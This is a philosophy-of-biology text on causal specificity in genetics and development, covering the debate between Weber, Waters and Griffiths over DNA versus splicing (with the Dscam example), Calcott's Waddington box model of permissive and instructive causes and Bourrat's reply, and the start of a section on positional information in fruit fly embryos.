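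Weber (2006), in *The Central Dogma as a Thesis of Causal Specificity*, argues that both hypotheses make sense as causal claims, without any notion of information. His main clue is an experiment by Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat, which Crick considered the most telling evidence. Fraenkel-Conrat separated the RNA of tobacco mosaic virus from its protein coat and built hybrid particles with RNA from a strain called HR and protein from another strain. When the hybrids infected plants, the new virus particles had HR protein. The experiment therefore amounted to two interventions. Changing the RNA changed the protein of the next generation, but changing the protein didn't change the RNA.

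Weber states the result using Waters's idea of an actual difference maker. As Weber presents it, X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if X causes Y, Y varies, and the variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y. Individuals with the same X then have the same Y, and giving every individual the same X would remove the differences in Y. If other causes also account for some of the variation, X is only *an* actual difference maker. Weber reads Crick's sequence hypothesis as the claim that nucleic acid is the actual difference maker for the proteins in a cell, and the central dogma as the claim that protein is not the actual difference maker for either proteins or nucleic acids.

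On this reading, the hypotheses hold for bacteria, where differences between RNA molecules come from differences between stretches of DNA and the polymerase is always the same. They fail for many genes in animals and plants, because the splicing proteins and polymerases vary too. These cells typically have three kinds of polymerase. By Waters's definition, the DNA, splicing proteins and polymerases are all actual difference makers. According to Weber, Waters answered that DNA is still the only *specific* one.

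Weber corrected one part of this answer by treating specificity as a matter of degree. He saw no principled number of states at which a cause starts to be specific. He represented the choice of polymerase as a variable with three values and its effect as a variable with two, since a given polymerase either transcribes a given gene or doesn't. By the measure published nine years later, the specificity of that choice is therefore at most 1 bit. Splicing proteins have more specificity than polymerases, chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging perhaps more still, and the DNA sequence the most. Weber offered this spectrum as a middle ground in the parity debate, on which genes would differ from other causes a great deal, but only in degree.

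### The polymerase as a switch

Griffiths and colleagues tried out their measure on a simple model of mRNA production, in which polymerase is either present or absent and the gene has one of four sequences. The model has the same formal structure as the four-station radio, so DNA and polymerase both score 1 bit if polymerase is present half of the time.

The tie occurs because the model has so few sequences. A real gene of 999 bases has 4^999 possible sequences. If all of them are equally probable, the gene has 1,998 bits of specificity for its transcript whenever polymerase is present. Even if polymerase were present only 1% of the time, DNA would still have about 20 bits of specificity and polymerase only 0.08. With so many possible sequences, the probability that polymerase is present hardly affects which cause ranks as more specific.

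The ranking changes if one counts only sequences that cells have. The cells of one animal carry almost exactly the same version of any given gene. Among those cells, the gene's sequence accounts for none of the variation in its transcripts, so its specificity falls from nearly 2,000 bits to 0, even though transcription works the same way. A polymerase that is present in some cells and absent in others can have a specificity of up to 1 bit, so it can rank above DNA.

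### Three ranges of variation

Griffiths and colleagues distinguish three ranges of variation over which one might measure a cause. *Potential* variation includes every value the cause could take, usually with equal probabilities. *Actual* variation includes only the values found in a real population, with their frequencies there. *Relevant* variation, proposed by Weber, lies between the two and includes the values that biologically normal interventions could produce, whether or not any organism has them.

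Weber calls an intervention biologically normal if a natural process such as spontaneous mutation could also have brought it about and the organism or cell could survive it. He takes the idea of restricting the alternatives from Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe. In their example, a student fails a test after a night of drinking. She would not have failed if she had stayed sober, or if a lion had eaten her teacher, but only the first possibility is worth thinking about. Weber argues that in biology, the possibilities worth thinking about are the changes that living things undergo while remaining alive.

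The case for excluding some potential variation rests largely on tRNA. An mRNA made up entirely of the base U normally produces a chain of identical amino acids. Suppose that after each step of the ribosome someone exchanged the cell's tRNAs for a set that pairs the codon UUU with a different amino acid. By choosing the exchanges, that person could make any protein of the same length from this mRNA. If such exchanges count as potential variation, tRNA has as much specificity for protein as mRNA does. So do the enzymes that load amino acids onto tRNA, since changing which amino acid they attach has the same result. Yet biologists regard tRNA and these enzymes as machinery for reading genetic information, not as carriers of it. Specificity would support the parity thesis if it were measured over all physically possible variation.

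Weber's two conditions exclude these interventions. Changing all of a cell's tRNAs would alter every protein the cell makes and kill it. A more delicate intervention might change only the few tRNA molecules about to enter one ribosome and remove them right afterwards. The cell could survive that, but no natural process does this. A mutation in a gene, by contrast, happens naturally, and the cell usually survives it.

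In a later conference paper, *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes*, Weber (2017) tried to avoid the word "normal", which is hard to pin down. He instead treats biological possibility as a matter of degree. A new genome is more possible the fewer changes it takes to reach it from an existing one. Changing two amino acids in a protein takes two mutations in the DNA. Doing the same through tRNA takes at least four interventions, because the tRNAs must change back each time before the ribosome reaches the next codon. For any given number of changes, then, DNA offers more variety. The comparison is plausible, but Weber acknowledges that the formal theory he relies on covers only strings of DNA. He assumes that it could be extended to populations of tRNA.

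Weber also thinks that actual variation is too narrow a criterion. Immature red blood cells can reach a stage where they make only haemoglobin. Because the protein doesn't vary, DNA makes no actual difference there, although it plays the same role in making the protein as in any other cell. The experiment by Matthaei and Nirenberg that opened the way to deciphering the genetic code also used a single artificial RNA, the all-U chain. Waters could reply, as Weber grants, that if every cell were like this, nobody would talk about genetic information, and DNA would look like a scaffold for assembling one product. That reply has some force, but it makes a gene's role in one cell depend on what happens in others.

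### One gene with 38,016 products

The fruit fly gene *Dscam* shows how much depends on this choice. It codes for a protein on the surface of nerve cells that helps them recognise one another. At four places in its transcript, the splicing machinery keeps one exon from a set of alternatives and discards the rest. The sets contain 12, 48, 33 and 2 exons, so the number of possible mRNAs is

12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016.

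If all 38,016 possible *Dscam* mRNAs are equally probable, splicing has log2 38,016 ≈ 15.2 bits of specificity for the mRNA. The nerve cells in a fly's brain all have the same *Dscam* gene, so DNA has 0 bits of specificity in that population, and any differences between the cells' *Dscam* proteins are due to splicing. Griffiths and colleagues chose the example to show that DNA isn't always the most specific cause of a cell's products.

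Weber (2016), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, objects to both the figure and the method. A measure of actual variation should reflect how often each variant occurs, and the 38,016 variants are unlikely to be equally common. Griffiths and colleagues assumed equal probabilities because they lacked data. If one variant made up half of the mRNAs and the others shared the rest equally, the score would fall from 15.2 bits to 8.6. DNA would still score 0, so better data could reduce splicing's lead but not reverse it.

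Weber's broader complaint is that scores based on actual variation differ too much between populations to allow systematic comparisons. This isn't a defect for someone asking about a particular population. The neurons of one brain and the flies of one species vary for different reasons, so a measure of actual variation should give different answers for them.

Griffiths and colleagues and Weber also disagree about what Waters meant. Griffiths and colleagues took the specificity of an actual difference maker to cover only the values found in the population. According to Weber, Waters required only that many of the cause's values occur there, and counted values that don't occur towards its specificity too. On Weber's reading, DNA can have an enormous specificity in any population in which it varies at all. But this reading doesn't help with *Dscam*, because DNA makes no actual difference among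 the neurons of one fly. Weber accepts this, and it is one of his reasons for preferring relevant variation to Waters's account.

### Dividing the credit

In other cases both the gene and the splicing vary. Humans have two genes related to *Dscam*, each with only three splice variants. If the six possible mRNAs are equally probable, the uncertainty about which one is made is log2 6, or about 2.6 bits. Learning which gene the mRNA came from removes 1 bit and leaves three variants. Learning which way it was spliced then removes the remaining log2 3, or about 1.6 bits.

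This is an instance of the *chain rule* for mutual information. With D for the gene, S for splicing and R for the finished mRNA,

I(do(D),do(S);R) = I(do(D);R) + I(do(S);R|do(D)).

The left-hand side is the information that the two causes together give about the mRNA. The first term on the right is the specificity of DNA alone, and the second is how much splicing adds once we know the gene. Griffiths and colleagues also considered a larger family of genes for molecules that hold vertebrate cells together, with about 100 genes and about 150 splice variants of each. This gives about 15,000 possible mRNAs, with the gene accounting for log2 100 ≈ 6.6 bits and splicing for log2 150 ≈ 7.2 bits.

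| Case | Genes | Splice variants per gene | DNA | Splicing, given the gene | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dscam* in the neurons of one fly | 1 | 38,016 | 0 bits | 15.2 bits | 15.2 bits |
| Human relatives of *Dscam* | 2 | 3 | 1 bit | 1.6 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Vertebrate cell adhesion genes | 100 | 150 | 6.6 bits | 7.2 bits | 13.9 bits |

The rule always gives the right total, but each cause's share can depend on the order in which the causes are considered. For the staircase lamp with two switches, whichever switch is considered first contributes 0 bits, and the other contributes the full bit. Each mRNA in the table can be traced to one gene and one way of joining its exons, so the shares there are the same in either order.

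The 6.6 bits for DNA in the last row come from the differences between 100 genes that every cell has, not from changes in any gene's sequence. Which of these genes a cell transcribes depends on how it regulates them. Someone asking why two cells make different adhesion molecules might therefore credit those bits to the regulatory molecules instead of DNA.

### Weber's reply

Griffiths and colleagues argued that the splicing machinery, like DNA, changes over evolutionary time, so its biologically normal variation must exceed what we find in any one population. If so, splicing might be as causally specific as DNA once unrealised possibilities count for both. Weber disagrees. The spliceosome cuts only where it finds certain short signals, at the two ends of each intron and at a point inside it. To measure splicing separately from DNA, we have to keep the primary transcript the same and vary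 only the machinery. But a transcript is very unlikely to contain a second set of signals in suitable places, so a spliceosome that responded to different signals would fail to splice the transcript at all rather than produce new variants.

Weber concludes that splicing has no unused potential, so its relevant variation is what Griffiths and colleagues had already counted. A spliceosome that changed its preferred signal after every cut could produce many more variants, but he excludes this possibility for the same reason he excludes the tRNA exchanges. He also sets aside *cryptic splice sites*, sequences that resemble the usual signals closely enough for the spliceosome to cut there by mistake. Such mistakes are rare and random, so they add little control over the product.

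DNA, on the other hand, has a vast unused potential for variation. A coding sequence of 999 bases, which Weber says is about average, corresponds to 333 amino acids, and there are 20^333 proteins of that length. If all of them are equally probable, the specificity of the sequence for the protein is 333 × log2 20, or about 1,439 bits. (Weber gives 1,441.6.) Strictly, the probabilities should be assigned to the DNA sequences, since they are the cause. If every codon that stands for an amino acid is equally probable, the result is about 1,378 bits, because some amino acids have six codons and others only one. Both figures are far larger than 15.2 bits.

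Almost none of those proteins will ever exist, and Weber anticipates the objection that they are irrelevant. He therefore allows only two amino acid substitutions, at any two positions in the protein:

log2 (333 × 332 / 2 × 20²) ≈ 24.4 bits.

That is a choice among 22,111,200 proteins. This slightly overcounts, because the 20 options at each position include the amino acid that was already there. With 19 alternatives, the result is 24.25 bits, still well above the score for *Dscam*.

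Weber describes these substitutions as the result of two point mutations, each changing a single base. But one base change can turn a codon into only nine others, so two point mutations can't produce all the proteins in his calculation. A gene of 999 bases has 999 × 998 / 2 × 9 = 4,486,509 double mutants, so the specificity is at most 22.1 bits. His conclusion still holds for two mutations, but not for one.

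| What may vary | Number of possibilities | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One base in a 999-base gene | 2,997 | at most 11.5 bits |
| Splicing of *Dscam* | 38,016 | 15.2 bits |
| Two bases in a 999-base gene | 4,486,509 | at most 22.1 bits |
| Two amino acids out of 333, as Weber counts them | 22,111,200 | 24.4 bits |
| All 333 amino acids | 20^333 | 1,439 bits |

*Dscam* has a longer coding sequence, about 6,000 bases. For a gene of that length, the limits are 14.1 bits with one mutation and 27.3 with two, so DNA again overtakes splicing only at the second mutation. In defining biological normality, Weber speaks of "a few" mutations without giving a number. That is enough for his purpose, but for this gene, which of the two causes ranks higher depends on whether "a few" means more than one.

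### Is the comparison fair?

An obvious objection to Weber is that he compares the splicing that actually occurs in a fly with mutations that might happen. His defence is that he applies the same test to both causes, and that splicing gains nothing from it because of how splice signals work. This would answer the objection if his claim about unused potential were secure, but his argument covers only new signals. A change in the splicing proteins might also produce new combinations of the exons that *Dscam* already has. If the machinery sometimes kept two exons from a set of alternatives, or skipped one that it normally keeps, there would be more than 38,016 products without any new signals. Some of these changes might arise by mutation and leave the fly alive, but nobody in this exchange counts them.

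The probabilities are a more serious problem. Weber gets 24.4 bits by treating all the double mutants as equally likely, although nearly every copy of a gene is unmutated. If one copy in a thousand had two substitutions and the rest had none, the DNA would have only about 0.04 bits of specificity for the protein. Weber can reply that he is measuring what would follow from a change in the gene, not how often such changes happen. But then his figure and the one for splicing describe very different situations. The splicing machinery produces its variety within the lifetime of a fly, while producing all the variety in Weber's figure would take at least 22 million mutated copies of the gene.

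Weber says that evolution need not be considered, because two mutations can easily occur within a few generations. But the parity thesis is about development, and a few generations is longer than the development of one animal. During development, the animal's cells share a genome, and splicing explains differences between them that the sequence of *Dscam* cannot. Over many generations, mutations in the gene produce proteins that no splicing of the old sequence could have produced. Both sides' calculations are sound enough, but they disagree about which of these facts a claim about the special role of genes should express.

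Weber answers that a gene's role lies in what would happen if its sequence were different, even in a cell where the sequence never changes. This fits the interventionist account of causation, which is about possible changes. But the result then depends heavily on which possibilities count, and Weber counts mutations but not tRNA exchanges because he considers only mutations biologically normal. Baxter (2019), in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, objects that geneticists often carry out laboratory interventions that are far from normal. These interventions can be useful and explanatory, so normality can't be what makes a cause worth citing in general.

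### Choosing a cause and choosing an aim

One way to settle the matter would be to choose the range of variation according to the purpose. The philosopher Lauren Ross argues that scientists choose what they want to explain or control, and that which causes best serve that purpose is then an objective matter. In the case of *Dscam*, someone who wants to know why neurons in one brain differ should use actual variation and will select splicing, while designing a new protein calls for a much wider range and leads to selecting DNA.

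In *Causal selection in context* (preprint, latest version October 2025), Farrell (2023) argues that aims and causes are not so easy to separate. Scientists' aims depend on the kinds of control they expect to have, and those expectations come from the causes they have already learned to manipulate. Geneticists have tools that exploit the pairing of bases between DNA and RNA, so they tend to ask questions they can answer with those tools. Farrell also draws on Helen Longino's study of research on human behaviour, which found that researchers mostly take up work by others who use the same approach. A scientist in a genetic research programme has in effect made genes part of the aim before comparing any causes.

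*Causal selection in context* supports this with cases in which a specific cause is not genetic. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disease in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. The severity of the symptoms varies finely with how much phenylalanine a patient eats, but is only patchily related to which mutations the patient has. Diet is therefore the more specific cause of severity, and doctors treat the disease by restricting it, but biologists still class phenylketonuria as a genetic disease. The ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea also selected a specific, non-genetic cause in their experiments on wood frog tadpoles, where small increases in the risk from predators led to correspondingly small changes in body size.

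Another of Farrell's cases, Huntington's disease, is less convincing. Farrell treats both the mutation and the disease as either present or absent, which makes the gene a switch. But the mutation is a repeated stretch of DNA, and people with more repeats tend to fall ill at a younger age. If the effect is the age of onset, the gene looks more like a dial, although an imprecise one. Phenylketonuria is a stronger case because diet has finer control over the effect in question, the severity of the symptoms.

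These points weaken the argument that genes have a special status because they score high on specificity. They don't make the choice of causes arbitrary, and Farrell doesn't say that it is. Nor do they change how specific a cause is once someone has fixed the effect, the range of variation and the probabilities. Waters hoped that specificity would help explain why so much research concentrates on DNA. Farrell suggests that the concentration of research may largely explain why specificity seems to set DNA apart. Decades of work with genetic tools have produced many successful explanations in which DNA is a specific cause. Philosophers who search those explanations for a general rule are working from a biased sample, because it leaves out explanations that biologists might have found if they had put as much effort into other causes.

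## The signal that starts an embryo's body axis

A small piece of tissue from one newt embryo can make another embryo form a second set of nerve, muscle and kidney tissue, largely from its own cells. Hans Spemann and his student Hilde Mangold reported this in *Induction of Embryonic Primordia by Implantation of Organizers from a Different Species* (1924) and called the tissue the organizer. Later embryologists got similar results with boiled tissue, a dye and even sand, which suggested that the responding cells needed only a trigger. Biologists call such a trigger a *permissive* cause, in contrast to an *instructive* cause, which determines the form of the response. In Calcott's model, a box of pins and falling balls, a permissive cause is more than an unspecific one, although the difference between permissive and instructive causes looks like one of specificity.

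### A second axis built from the host's cells

Spemann already knew that pieces of a newt embryo could often trade places without harm at the start of *gastrulation*, the stage when cells on the embryo's surface begin to move inside through an opening called the blastopore. If he swapped pieces of future skin and future brain, each developed into the tissue normal for its new location. But a piece from the upper lip of the blastopore, moved to a region of future skin, gave rise to a small second body axis, the line of structures that runs from head to tail. Because the graft and its host belonged to the same species, Spemann couldn't tell which had supplied the cells of the second axis.

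Mangold solved this by moving the piece between two species, one with pigmented cells and one without. In one host, the second neural tube (the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord) was mostly host cells, with a narrow strip of graft cells in its floor. In another, it was entirely host cells. The graft had sunk below the surface and formed a second notochord, the rod that stiffens an early embryo's back. One embryo's second axis had ear vesicles, muscle segments and kidney ducts, but no brain or eyes.

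Embryologists call this kind of effect *induction*. *Organizing the Vertebrate Embryo* (Dawid, 2004) defines it as a change in the fate of cells in response to signals from other cells. The ability to respond is called *competence*. Normal development also depends on the organizer. According to the review *Neural induction drives body axis formation during embryogenesis*, an embryo without organizer activity forms only a "belly piece", with no nervous system or other structures of the back.

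Spemann and Mangold chose the word "organizer" over "determiner" because the effect seemed to have puzzling features found only in living things. They did not claim to know how it worked. The graft might keep directing the host's cells, or it might only stimulate them to start gastrulation, after which development would proceed as in any embryo. They said they hoped for the first possibility, because the second would again leave the orderly arrangement of the parts inaccessible to experiment.

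### A response prepared in advance

Later experiments supported the second answer. Weber recounts in *Philosophy of Developmental Biology* (2022) that boiled organizer tissue had much the same effect as live tissue, and so did various extracts of it. The dye methylene blue and particles of sand could also mimic the organizer. Sand can't contain directions for building a nervous system, so the organizing power seemed to lie in the responding cells.

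Newts respond to such crude stimuli unusually readily, while the frogs used in later research rarely do, if at all. But the review *Neural Conversion and Patterning of Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* reports that frog cells from tissue that normally becomes skin also became neural without any organizer when experimenters briefly separated them from one another. Weber describes the explanation molecular biologists reached in the 1990s. Proteins called BMPs normally keep these cells from becoming nervous tissue. The organizer secretes other proteins that inactivate the BMPs, and the cells then continue on a path to which they were already committed. The organizer therefore removes an obstacle to neural development rather than starting it, as Spemann had thought it did.

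Spemann eventually said that he had always regarded the organizer's action as a trigger, and accepted that much of the complexity lay in the responding tissue. Yet he insisted that a live graft did more than sand could. It determined the direction of the new axis, even against the host's own, and arranged the lenses and ear vesicles in the right order. If the graft was dead, the host determined both. A graft from an early gastrula induced a head, and one from a late gastrula induced a tail. Otto Mangold, Hilde Mangold's widower, divided the tissue into four regions after it had moved inside the embryo. One region induced an almost complete head, and another induced a spinal cord and a limb.

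Weber infers that organizer tissue can act both as a switch and as a fine-grained cause. The two roles are compatible because they involve different variables. The first variable is whether a graft is present, which has two values and so at most 1 bit of specificity for what the host does. The second is which of Otto Mangold's four regions the graft comes from, which could have up to 2 bits if each region reliably induced its own structures. Embryologists make a similar distinction when they define an organizer. According to *Cell biology of the chick organizer*, a true organizer must be able both to induce the responding tissue and to pattern it into a coherent set of structures.

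### Permissive and instructive causes

The terms "permissive" and "instructive" go back to a 1968 paper on induction by the embryologist Howard Holtzer. The developmental biologist Scott Gilbert explains them with the example of a textbook. Reviewers who persuade the author to change a chapter are instructive causes of the book's content. The publisher and printer are permissive causes, because the book wouldn't exist without them but they don't affect its content.

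The organizer became the standard example of a cause that was thought to be instructive but turned out to be permissive. It leads to nearly a whole embryo, with hundreds of cell types in the right places, so it was natural to assume that its signal carried detailed directions. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, in a passage that Calcott quotes, describe the surprise of finding that the organizer provides only "a signal of little complexity".

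Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. This fits the organizer well, because a signal that is either present or absent can carry at most 1 bit, whereas the genes of the responding cells can vary in a vast number of ways. If Woodward is right, biologists could identify permissive causes by ranking all the causes of an outcome by SPEC, and wouldn't need a separate distinction between permissive and instructive causes.

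### The Waddington box

Calcott tested the suggestion on a model that combines two older ideas. The embryologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, each ending in a different type of tissue. Francis Galton built a board on which balls bounce off rows of pins into a line of buckets. Calcott's *Waddington box* is a Galton board with two slots at the top, movable pins and four buckets at the bottom. The slots represent the presence and absence of an inducing signal, the pins represent the genes, and the buckets represent the types of tissue that can form.

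The box has 66 holes for pins, so there are 2^66 possible layouts, or about 74 billion billion. Calcott reduced the number to 3,306,664 with a few rules about spacing, and replaced realistic physics with simple steps. A pin just beside the ball's path pushes it one place away, and a pin directly in its path sends it two places left or right with equal probability. A computer could then calculate, for every layout, the probability that a ball from each slot would reach each bucket.

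Calcott compared four layouts, with both slots equally likely.

| Layout | Ball from slot 1 | Ball from slot 2 | Entropy of the bucket | Specificity of the slot | Uncertainty left about the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced pins | any bucket, more often towards the left | any bucket, more often towards the right | 1.99 bits | 0.184 bits | 1.81 bits |
| Single funnel | bucket 3 | bucket 3 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
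| Fuzzy switch | bucket 1 or 2 | bucket 3 or 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Precise switch | bucket 2 | bucket 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Only the last layout works like a reliable developmental switch, in which each setting leads to a different tissue. Neither a low nor a high specificity score identifies it. The two lowest scores belong to the funnel, where the choice of slot makes no difference, and the evenly spaced pins, where it makes only a noisy difference. At the high end, the fuzzy switch also scores 1 bit.

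The two switches differ in the entropy of the bucket, which is the uncertainty about where a ball will land. The fuzzy switch uses all four buckets, so the entropy is 2 bits, and knowing the slot removes only 1 of them. The precise switch uses two buckets, so the entropy is 1 bit, and knowing the slot removes all of it, which is what Calcott means by precision.

In large mappings too, one cause can be more specific than another but less precise. Calcott imagines a radio dial with 100 positions, each of which picks at random between two stations of its own. If the positions are equally likely, the dial has log2 100, or about 6.6 bits, of specificity for the station, far more than the 2 bits of an ordinary four-station dial on a radio that is always on. The 100-position dial is less precise, however, because each position can play either of two stations.

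A switch needs some specificity as well as precision, and only the last of the four layouts has both. The funnel is also precise, since every ball lands in bucket 3, but its slots control nothing.

According to Calcott, a precise switch is a permissive cause only if it might not have been a precise switch. Two slots can carry at most 1 bit, while four buckets allow 2 bits of uncertainty, so the slots can control the outcome precisely only if something else has restricted the balls to fewer buckets. In the last layout, the pins do this. Balls from the same slot take various paths but end up in the same bucket, without the feedback that a thermostat uses. Waddington called such reliability in embryos *canalisation*, and Calcott calls a permissive cause a canalised switch. A radio's on/off switch isn't a permissive cause, because it works as a switch wherever the dial is.

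### What the pins control

A straightforward ranking by specificity puts the slots above the pins, even though the pins ought to be the instructive cause in this model. In a competitive comparison with all layouts equally likely, the two slots have about 0.67 bits of specificity for the bucket, while the pins, with more than three million layouts, have only 0.26.

Part of the reason is that there are only four buckets, which limits any cause to 2 bits. Calcott grants that more buckets might raise the pins' score. But the competitive comparison also averages over the slots, which hides the pins' effect. With the fuzzy switch, a ball from a randomly chosen slot is equally likely to land in any of the four buckets. With evenly spaced pins, the probabilities are 22%, 28%, 28% and 22%. Changing from one layout to the other therefore hardly affects how often balls land in each bucket overall, although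 it turns a fairly good switch into a very poor one.

A hierarchical comparison shows this by treating the pins as the background cause and measuring their specificity for the relation between slot and bucket. This relation is a pair of probability distributions over the buckets, one for each slot. The 3,306,664 layouts produce 5,683 different pairs, and the pins have about 8.2 bits of specificity for which pair results. A radio dial would need nearly 300 equally likely positions, each with its own station, to have the same specificity. The score would be about 12.5 bits if all the pairs were equally common, but some are much more common than others. For example, 19,426 layouts produce the precise switch in the table, and only 232 produce the single funnel.

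On this analysis, the pins are instructive because they have fine control over what the slots do, though not over where balls land. Woodward's suggestion is therefore partly right, since the instructive cause is highly specific and the permissive one isn't. But the two are specific for different things, so comparing their specificity for the same outcome can rank them in the wrong order.

In an embryo, it makes sense to hold the DNA fixed as the background cause and ask what the inducing signal does, because the DNA changes more slowly. The signal reaches some cells and not others within hours or days, while the DNA stays the same throughout development and changes only over generations. In the radio example, the choice of background is arbitrary, because one can tune the radio and switch it on in either order.

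The pins correspond to regulatory DNA, the sequences that determine under what conditions a cell uses a gene. A mutation there can change which signals a gene responds to and how reliably. The calculations in the dispute over the causal parity thesis concerned DNA's specificity for the RNA or protein it codes for. Calcott argues that DNA may also be highly specific for the conditions under which cells make those products. This kind of fine control can be useful without increasing variety. In the box, its most important use is to rule out unwanted outcomes, so that a simple signal gets a dependable response.

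### Bourrat's objection

Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, replied that specificity is enough to distinguish the two kinds of cause. Calcott had measured only the range of a cause's influence and left out Woodward's other kind of specificity, one-to-one specificity. Precision is only half of one-to-one specificity, which also requires each effect to come from a single setting of the cause. Bourrat proposed measuring both kinds, using the normalized variation of information for one-to-one specificity, and keeping the competitive comparison. On this proposal, a permissive cause scores lower on both measures than the other causes of the same effect.

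If the radio's switch is equally likely to be on or off, it meets this definition only when there are at least ten stations. Bourrat says the distinction "loses its appeal" when there are fewer.

Calcott conceded in his reply that precision is related to one-to-one specificity, which he had not discussed, but denied that this undermined his analysis. A cause can be precise without being one-to-one, as the marble's starting point on the tray was. He also objected to Bourrat's premise that permissive causes are background conditions, such as the oxygen around a match, and instructive causes are triggers, such as striking it. An inducing signal is a trigger whether it is instructive or permissive. Embryologists wanted to know which it was, and they did not reclassify it as a background condition when they decided that it was permissive.

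Calcott's last objection was that a radio is too simple a model, because nothing in it can change how the switch works. To match the box, turning the dial would have to change the switch's options, for example from jazz or classical music to jazz or the news, and sometimes make the switch unreliable. Bourrat had already suggested adding a second dial that would do this. In his rejoinder, he argued that a radio with a second dial is easier to understand than a box with millions of layouts, and no further from real biology.

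### Which points stand

Bourrat is right that Calcott overlooked part of Woodward's account, and that one-to-one specificity distinguishes the two switches. Expressed as SPEC divided by the joint entropy, it is 1 for the precise switch, 0.5 for the fuzzy one, and 0 for the funnel, which precision alone doesn't distinguish from a switch. For these four layouts, Bourrat's measure works better than Calcott's.

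The advantage disappears when several settings have the same effect. Suppose the box had eight equally likely slots, four leading to bucket 2 and four to bucket 3. The slots would still control the bucket precisely, but their one-to-one score would fall from 1 to 1/3. The newt embryo resembles this version of the box more than the original, because live tissue, boiled tissue and methylene blue can all set off a similar response. The two boxes differ on Bourrat's measure but not on precision. Calcott wanted a term for what the boxes have in common, so his measure is not redundant.

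Bourrat's classification also has trouble with the box. He counts a cause as more permissive the *less* one-to-one it is. Other things being equal, the fuzzy switch would then be more permissive than the precise one, even though the reliability of induction was what needed explaining. The competitive comparison gives a worse result, because the slots come out as the instructive cause and the pins as the permissive one. This reverses the biological interpretation that the model was built to represent. Calcott remarks that neither would count as instructive under Bourrat's method, because both have low specificity for the bucket. But Bourrat's definition is relative, and the slots score higher than the pins on both of his measures. Their one-to-one score is at least 0.29, whereas the pins score about 0.01 because so many layouts do the same thing.

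Adding a second dial to the radio doesn't fix the competitive comparison. If the modified radio is equivalent to the box, one has to hold the second dial still to see what it does to the switch, which is a hierarchical analysis. Bourrat ends by agreeing that holding a variable fixed in this way reveals details that a global comparison misses. The choice between the two models then depends mainly on which is easier to follow.

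His other point, that "permissive" has more than one meaning, is stronger than the debate about measures suggests. Weber examines definitions by the developmental biologists Norman Wessells and Jonathan Slack, on which a permissive cause determines only whether development continues along a single path or stops, while an instructive cause determines which of several paths the cells take. For example, the outgrowth of the brain that becomes the eye can make the tissue above it form a lens instead of skin. By this standard the organizer is instructive, because it turns future skin into nervous tissue. The slots in Calcott's precise switch are instructive too, since they send the ball to one bucket or another. A permissive cause would be more like a gate that either lets the ball fall or holds it.

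None of the measures can capture that distinction. A signal that selects between stopping and continuing has two settings and two outcomes, as does one that selects between skin and lens. If both are reliable and their settings are equally likely, each has 1 bit of specificity, perfect precision and a one-to-one score of 1. Weber concludes that the distinction is qualitative and depends on the biological idea of a developmental path. This limits the scope of Calcott's analysis without refuting it. The analysis explains how a simple signal can reliably select a complex outcome, whatever the signal is called.

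### Where the detail comes from

Calcott's box shows how a cause with little specificity can have a large effect. Only about one layout in 170 produces the precise switch in the table, so singling out those layouts takes about 7.4 bits. The layout is fixed before anyone drops a ball, and the choice of slot then adds 1 bit. If each bucket set off a machine with thousands of moving parts, the effect would be far more elaborate, but the slot would still have 1 bit of specificity for it. SPEC counts how many differences in the outcome depend on the setting of the cause. It doesn't measure what the possible outcomes have in common or how complicated each one is.

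Early embryologists thus had no good reason to infer a complex signal from a complex result. A better test is to change the trigger and the responding system separately and see which change alters the details of the result. Spemann and Mangold mention such evidence. When they exchanged pieces of future skin and brain between two species of newt, each piece developed to suit its new position but kept its own species' characteristics. They also report that a colleague, Geinitz, had just induced second axes in newts with organizers from frogs and toads, so a signal from a distant relative could still start a response in newt cells.

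A cell's competence to respond to a signal depends on its current state, including which genes are active, as well as on the genes it has. All the cells of an embryo have essentially the same DNA, and Weber notes that frog cells remain open to outside signals only for a limited time, so a cell can stop responding even though its genes haven't changed. Earlier signals help to produce the cell's current state. Calcott's pins represent a genetic state that stays fixed during development, so to include these changes in the model, some of the pins would have to move while the ball is falling.

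## Molecules that tell a fruit fly cell where it is

In an early fruit fly embryo, the levels of a few proteins vary from head to tail, and cells develop differently depending on those levels. The information the levels provide about a cell's location is called *positional information*, a term the biologist Lewis Wolpert introduced in 1969. *Positional information revisited* distinguishes a positional signal from an inductive one, such as the organizer's, partly because a positional signal specifies multiple states. A positional signal should therefore behave more like a dial than a switch. Biologists have tested this by measuring positional information in bits, and found that four proteins together provide about 4.1 bits of information about a cell's location. That figure comes from observing normal embryos, so on its own it doesn't show that the proteins control what the cells become.

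### From gradients to stripes

A *morphogen* is a substance whose concentration varies across a tissue and affects what the cells there become. *Maternal patterning in early Drosophila embryos* (Wieschaus, 2026) describes the three gradients that a fly embryo gets from its mother. The mother deposits RNA for the protein Bicoid at the front of the egg, and the protein spreads backwards, becoming scarcer with distance. RNA for a second protein, Hunchback, is present throughout the egg, but the protein Nanos blocks its translation at the rear, so Hunchback levels fall steeply around the middle. The third protein, Capicua, is plentiful in the middle and scarce at both ends, where signals through the receptor Torso lead to its destruction.

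These gradients control the *gap genes*, which are active in broad regions of the embryo. The four main ones are *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* and the embryo's own copy of *hunchback*. Their proteins influence one another and control the *pair-rule genes*, which are active in narrow stripes that outline the segments of the future larva.

### How many settings a noisy dial has

The gas burner's knob had eight positions by stipulation, but a protein's level varies continuously. If its effects were free of noise, infinitely many levels could each have a different effect, and the specificity measure would then be infinite. In practice, noise makes nearby levels indistinguishable, which limits the number of useful settings.

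In the simplest case, the settings of the cause follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance S, and the effect equals the setting plus independent Gaussian noise with variance N. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance V is ½ log2(2πeV). The effect has a variance of S + N overall, but only N once we know the setting, so the mutual information is

½ log2(2πe(S + N)) − ½ log2(2πeN) = ½ log2(1 + S/N).

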